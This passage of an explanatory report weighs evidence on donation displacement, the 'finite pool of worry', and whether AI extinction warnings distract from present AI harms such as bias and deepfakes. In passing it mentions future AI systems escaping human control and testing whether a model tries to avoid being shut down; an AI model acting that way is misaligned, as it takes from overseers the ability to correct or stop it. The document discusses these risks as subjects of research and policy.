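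The researchers have offered different explanations for the early rise in other donations. Smith suggested that an appeal reminds people to give to other causes too, in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022). The 2017 paper had argued against this, because people who never gave to disaster appeals did not give more to other charities. It explained the rise by the satisfaction people get from giving, which they can get from different charities and at different times. The difference matters to fundraisers because a reminder could help many charities, while satisfaction from one gift may eventually replace the wish to make another.

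Other studies have found more displacement. In *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues examined donations in the six weeks after disasters abroad. Gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9%, while gifts to American political campaigns fell by 18.8%. These percentages don't show how many cents each extra dollar displaced, because the two totals may be very different. Some donors may also have postponed their political gifts until after the six weeks. Still, the drop in political giving is a reason for funders not to assume that new money was previously idle.

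Deryugina and Marx cite a 2019 review that called the evidence on whether people give a fixed total to charity "decidedly mixed". Many laboratory experiments find that encouraging people to give to one charity reduces their gifts to others. These experiments may exaggerate the effect, since people in a laboratory can't easily fund a gift by saving less or spending less on dinner. Surveys may understate it. Nearly 80% of American households said that giving after disasters didn't affect their other donations, but people may not want to admit that it did.

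These studies are about relief after well-publicized disasters. A charity trying to prevent a disaster has no victims to show and may attract far fewer new donors. The results also don't apply directly to governments. If a legislature fixes the safety budget before dividing it, money for the dam comes from something else in that budget, even if people donate generously after a tornado.

### Worry and attention

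Even when the total budget isn't fixed, people's capacity for concern might be limited. According to the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, when people worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. If this is true, a campaign about a rare disaster could weaken public support for work on frequent harms, even if it took no money directly from that work.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test because a new threat suddenly dominated daily life. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, asking in four ways how serious climate change was. Three answers did not change significantly. The fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

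In the second survey, 55% considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose COVID-19. The two were almost level as threats to Britain's own future. Concern about climate change hardly moved, even though the country had been under restrictions for three months.

The study had no comparison group unaffected by the pandemic. School strikes, wildfires and other climate news between the two surveys could have raised concern, and the pandemic could then have lowered it. Evensen and colleagues checked whether people who had heard about these events had changed their views more, and found no significant link, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

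Attention to climate change, by contrast, fell during the pandemic. Before it, about 0.145% of location-tagged British tweets mentioned "climate". From March to August 2020, only 0.064% did, a fall of more than half. Tweets about COVID-19 made up just 1.5% of the total, too few to explain the fall merely by adding to the number of tweets, so users must have written about climate change less often relative to everything else. Pandemic restrictions also made large climate protests difficult, which may have left users with less to write about.

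Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. The same team's early results, presented as *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), showed the same pattern for terrorism. It makes sense that attention is more limited than worry, because a person can worry about two things all day but can't read two articles at once, and a newspaper has only one front page.

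In other circumstances, worry about one hazard may still reduce worry about another. Research after the 2008 recession suggested that economic trouble reduced concern about climate change, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that this concern also falls during armed conflicts. But worry may also spread from one threat to others, as *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* explains. People may also deliberately decide that a slow hazard can wait until an emergency is over. Their worry about it would then fall because they had sensibly changed their priorities, not because they were unable to worry about both.

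Limited attention can affect a safety budget even if there is no limit to how much people can worry. Suppose a county council has time to consider ten proposals a year. If councillors spend four meetings on the dam, they may not get to the junction proposals until the following year, even though they are all still just as worried about crashes.

### The argument over AI extinction and present harms

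People who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for years about whether attention to one danger takes away from another. Some mainly fear that future systems could escape human control and kill everyone. Others work on harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation, and several of them argue that talk of extinction distracts from this work.

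A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that such talk encourages countries to race one another to develop AI and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. Thorstad, who criticised estimates of the value of preventing extinction, similarly says that companies use the subject to look responsible while avoiding pressure over the harm they are already doing, and that politicians use it to hide their failure to act.

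The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini has said that putting hypothetical harms first diverts money and lawmakers' attention. A company has an interest in lawmakers regulating systems that don't exist yet instead of the products it sells now. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also said that fears about human extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material.

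### Three experiments on concern about AI

The best evidence on individual opinions comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, mostly American and some British. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

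If people had a fixed amount of concern, headlines about extinction should have lowered their ratings of present harms. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read those headlines and the control group.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
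| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of present harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact of present harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people take extinction more seriously without consistently making them take present harms less seriously. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which had 3,000 participants. It did not recur in the third, which had 4,800. People in the third experiment also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

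This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants saw only five headlines and answered straight afterwards. They could also rate every harm highly without giving anything up, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce or a foundation with one grant left has to choose. Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

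The experiments used surveys to measure concern, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. This could happen without a change in public opinion, because officials and foundations choose where most of the money goes.

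### Grants, laws and summits

There is some evidence that funding for work on AI's present harms grew in 2023, when warnings about extinction first received wide coverage. In 2021, the Ford Foundation had granted $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023 it granted the group another $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms, though they set no timetable.

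*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) replies to the distraction argument by citing 2023 evidence from Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady on indicators including Google searches and funding. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms, but it can't show what would have happened without warnings about existential risk. Interest in every aspect of AI grew after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so grants for work on present harms might have grown even faster without those warnings. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so some effects on funding may not have appeared by 2023. A funder who wants to know about displacement today needs newer figures.

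The political evidence from that year points both ways. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. At the British government's AI Safety Summit, three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to extinction, and one was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes could deal with other harms better. That may be right, but the summit had a limited number of roundtables, so attention to one hazard did take from attention to others.

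Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into two steps. The first is that talk of extinction increases investment and hype, gives technology executives more influence, lets companies steer the debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about those risks. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. The philosophers doubt both. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and that executives were powerful before anyone discussed extinction. They also point to California, where the governor signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one about catastrophic risks.

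Their objections show that the argument's supporters have not proved cause and effect, but there could still be some displacement. The California example is weak, because legislators could have spent the time they gave to the vetoed bill on something else, and one state's decisions are little evidence of what other governments do. One of the paper's authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. The paper does concede that there may be some trade-offs, and that companies could use talk of distant dangers to play down present harm.

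The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used to make the distraction argument and has since said he was wrong. He distinguishes between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that influence policy, and believes neither has happened. He thinks people working on extinction and on present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, though they are generally unwilling to work together. Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint, that present harms draw talent and money away from them. The headline experiments, as reported, don't test this complaint, because they measure only how warnings about extinction affect concern about present harms.

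### Work that could reduce both kinds of AI risk

The choice between preventing rare disasters and reducing frequent harms matters less if the same work does both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. For example, if misinformation made it harder for governments to cooperate, it could also make them slower to contain a pandemic. Reducing misinformation would then have a second benefit that a comparison of separate budgets leaves out. The paper doesn't estimate the size of these possible links, so a funder can't yet tell whether this benefit is large or negligible.

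Not every measure reduces both kinds of harm. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from AI training data. This could be a priority for someone concerned about present harms, but may do nothing to stop a future system from escaping control. An engineer who spends a month cleaning data can't spend the same month testing whether a model tries to avoid being shut down. Choosing between them still means comparing how much good each would do, even if separate donors fund the two kinds of work.

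Better figures on displacement would narrow the dispute but not end it. Suppose each dollar spent on preventing extinction took 20 cents from work on present harms. The dollar would be worth spending if it did more than a fifth as much good as a dollar spent on present harms, provided the other 80 cents had no better use. Someone who thinks AI has practically no chance of causing extinction would say it doesn't do that much good, while someone who puts the chance at several per cent, and believes the money can reduce it, might support the spending even if the whole dollar came from work on present harms.
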